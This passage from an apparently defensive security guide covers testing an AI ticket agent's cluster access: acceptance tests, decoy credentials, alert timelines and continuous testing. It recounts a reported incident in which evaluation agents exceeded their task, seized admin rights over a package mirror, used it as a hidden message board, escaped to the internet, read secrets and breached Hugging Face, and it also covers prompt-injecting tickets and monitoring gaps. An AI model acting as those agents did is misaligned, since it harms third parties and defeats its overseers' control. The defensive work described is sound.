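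A careful reviewer using either OWASP list could find the shared bucket, since the ticket system's role can read more than attachments. But she would first have to know that the billing team keeps invoices there, which no general checklist can include.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test checks what the agent can do on the running cluster. The company should run these tests before the agent starts work. Most of them need a control, a second attempt that should succeed, to show that the first attempt didn't fail just because a service was down.

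| Question | Test | Passing result | How a false pass arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent connect to services it doesn't need? | Try each one from a copy of the agent's pod and, at the same time, from a pod with permission | The copy fails and the permitted pod connects | The copy lacks the agent's labels, so the refuse-all policy blocks it from everything |
| Can a permitted service fetch data for the agent that it shouldn't have? | With the agent's login, ask the ticket system for a harmless test file in the billing folder and for a real attachment | Only the attachment arrives | The team misspells the test file's name, or tests stored files but not web addresses |
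| Can the agent get the node's cloud credentials? | Request a metadata session token from the copy and from the node itself | Only the node gets one | The team tests one type of node, or only the IPv4 address |
| What can the agent's identity do? | Work out its effective permissions, and those of a test account with a known excess right | The agent has only approved rights, and the check finds the test account's excess | The check covers one namespace, or leaves out groups and cloud roles |
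| Does the pod hold credentials it shouldn't? | Plant a fake password in the copy, then search its files and environment variables | The search finds the fake and nothing unapproved | The scanner recognises the fake's format but not that of a real password |
| Does a retired credential still work? | Try it and a valid one from a machine that can connect to the service | The service rejects the retired one and accepts the valid one | The team tests one service, while another still accepts the credential |
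| Do the controls hold if a ticket misleads the agent? | Send the forbidden request directly from the copy, without the model | The service refuses the request and logs it | The team uses a malicious ticket instead, and the model happens to ignore it |
| Does anyone notice misuse? | Use a decoy credential | The person on call gets an alarm within the agreed time | The team told that person about the test |

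In the first test, the copy should also connect to the agent's four permitted services. If it can't, it isn't a true copy of the agent's pod, and its failed connections to the other 196 don't show that the agent can't reach them.

For the permissions test, the team can query the API server for what an account is allowed to do. The Kubernetes command that lists these permissions covers one namespace at a time, so the company would have to run it in all 25. The command also doesn't show what the account could do through other identities it has the right to use.

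Testing with malicious tickets is worthwhile, but it measures the model's behaviour more than the agent's access. If the model obeys 1% of such tickets, a team that tries 100 has a 37% chance of never seeing it obey (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Even after 300 attempts without a failure, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A direct request to the ticket system usually gets the same answer every time, so one attempt with a control is much stronger evidence.

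Some access faults are intermittent. For example, a pod that starts before the network plugin has processed its policy can briefly have access that the policy should block. If this happens in one start out of 50, a team that tests 20 starts has about a 33% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The team would need to test about 150 starts for a 95% chance.

The team should repeat the tests after every change to the agent's tools, the network plugin, the node type, a role or a helper service. It should also run them on a regular schedule, because other teams can change the agent's access without knowing it, as the billing team did with its invoices.

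### A decoy credential

A decoy credential is a working login that no program needs and that gives access to nothing valuable, so any use of it is suspicious. The example company could create a service account called `backup-reader`, give it no roles, and leave its token in a settings file in the agent's container. An alarm on the API server's audit log would go off whenever anyone used the token.

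But the ticket agent can't connect to the API server, so this decoy would catch only someone who copied the token and used it elsewhere. To detect the agent trying a credential it found, the company needs a second decoy for a service the agent can reach, such as a login to the ticket system that opens an empty queue.

A decoy account may also have more rights than its creator intended. If the monitoring tool's binding for all service accounts were still in place, `backup-reader` could read every pod description in the cluster. The company should run the permissions test on the decoy too. It should also keep a private list of decoys, or the next search for stale accounts may remove them.

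The July case gives some reason to think decoys work on agents. The agent that found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset tested them before sharing them, so a decoy would probably have raised an alarm. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research environment but hasn't reported any results.

Even if no alarm goes off, someone may have read the decoy. An attacker may recognise it or have no use for it, or the alarm may be broken. The team can check the alarm by using the decoy once a month, without telling the person on call when, and measuring how long the response takes.

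### The alerts of June and July 2026

OpenAI's report also shows what its monitoring detected before and after the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that agents were using the package mirror as a message board and to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

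The sweep showed that a workload was looking for services. It couldn't show that agents had gained administrator rights over the mirror the evening before, because they had gained them by sending requests to a service they were allowed to use. But the investigation had already found behaviour that nobody intended, so missing information doesn't fully explain the decision to continue. Another internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see its significance in early July.

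The next alert, on July 5, came after heavy agent activity had made the mirror unavailable. Responders then found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands, almost nine days after agents first obtained administrator rights. Outage alerts don't detect takeovers. If the agents had made fewer requests, the mirror might have kept running and nobody would have looked. The investigation also couldn't reveal flaws that agents hadn't yet used, such as the one that got them back on the internet on July 8.

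OpenAI's report mentions no further alert until July 19, so apparently no alert led the company to discover the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. This was a possible signal, but the report doesn't say whether the block raised an alarm.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the security tool detected unusual identity-related requests involving the mirror's roles. The alert didn't show that an evaluation was responsible or any link to Hugging Face, which OpenAI established the next day.

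Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read the 956 secrets, at 14:43, and taken control of a node, by 15:59. Stopping the right runs within 30 minutes of the alert would have prevented both. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert from its newer system, which monitors models' written reasoning, if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

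OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it doesn't report how often the system raises false alarms. Responders who get many false alarms may dismiss a real one.

A narrow network policy makes alerts easier to interpret. If the policy allows the ticket agent to reach only four services, an attempt to reach a fifth means that the agent has a faulty setting, has strayed from its task or is under someone else's control, whereas an extra connection on an open network may mean nothing. NSA and CISA similarly recommend alerts when an account requests resources it has no permission to use. Standard network policies don't record blocked connections, so the company needs a plugin that does.

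### Continuous testing and the access it needs

A gap that opens at a random time lasts, on average, half the interval between tests before one can find it. That is three and a half days with weekly tests and 12 hours with daily tests, which is about as long as agents at Hugging Face took to get from one worker to several clusters. Hourly tests reduce the average to 30 minutes. They are practical because trying 196 blocked connections one after another, with a five-second limit on each, takes about 16 minutes.

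Automated testing has its own risks, because a program that can test access to every system may also be able to reach them all. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on July 19 included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A central testing program with an administrator's token would be at least as attractive a target.

The example company can avoid this by dividing the work. The connection tester can be a copy of the agent's pod without any tokens, so an attacker who took it over would gain only the routes that the agent already has. It shouldn't get a special network rule that lets it connect everywhere, because that would open new routes and the results would no longer apply to the agent.

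The permissions tester can ask the API server whether a given account may perform a given action. Permission to ask doesn't allow the tester to perform the action. Impersonation, another common way to check permissions, would let the tester act as the account.

The tester can't follow every path without knowing which credentials each Secret contains, but permission to read all Secrets would make it extremely powerful. It can use the credential inventory instead, although the inventory will miss copies that nobody recorded, such as the token in `ticket-settings`. A person with temporary access could search for those every few months. The company should store the test results where its agents can't read them, because a list of open routes and excessive permissions would help an attacker plan a path.

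Fixed tests check only the paths somebody has thought of. OpenAI points out that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It recommends that companies continuously use their own AI agents to try to break their security rules. Such agents could find combinations of changes like the one that led to the invoices. But OpenAI is still developing its own system for this and has published no results. The July intrusions themselves began in a security test whose agents went beyond their task.

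A company like the one in the example is better off running simple scripts on the real cluster and keeping AI testers in a separate copy. The copy should contain invented data and credentials that work nowhere else, and have no route to the internet or to the real cluster. The copy will differ from the real cluster in some details, so a person should confirm each path the AI testers find. Once the company has closed a path, it can add a harmless version of it to the hourly tests.
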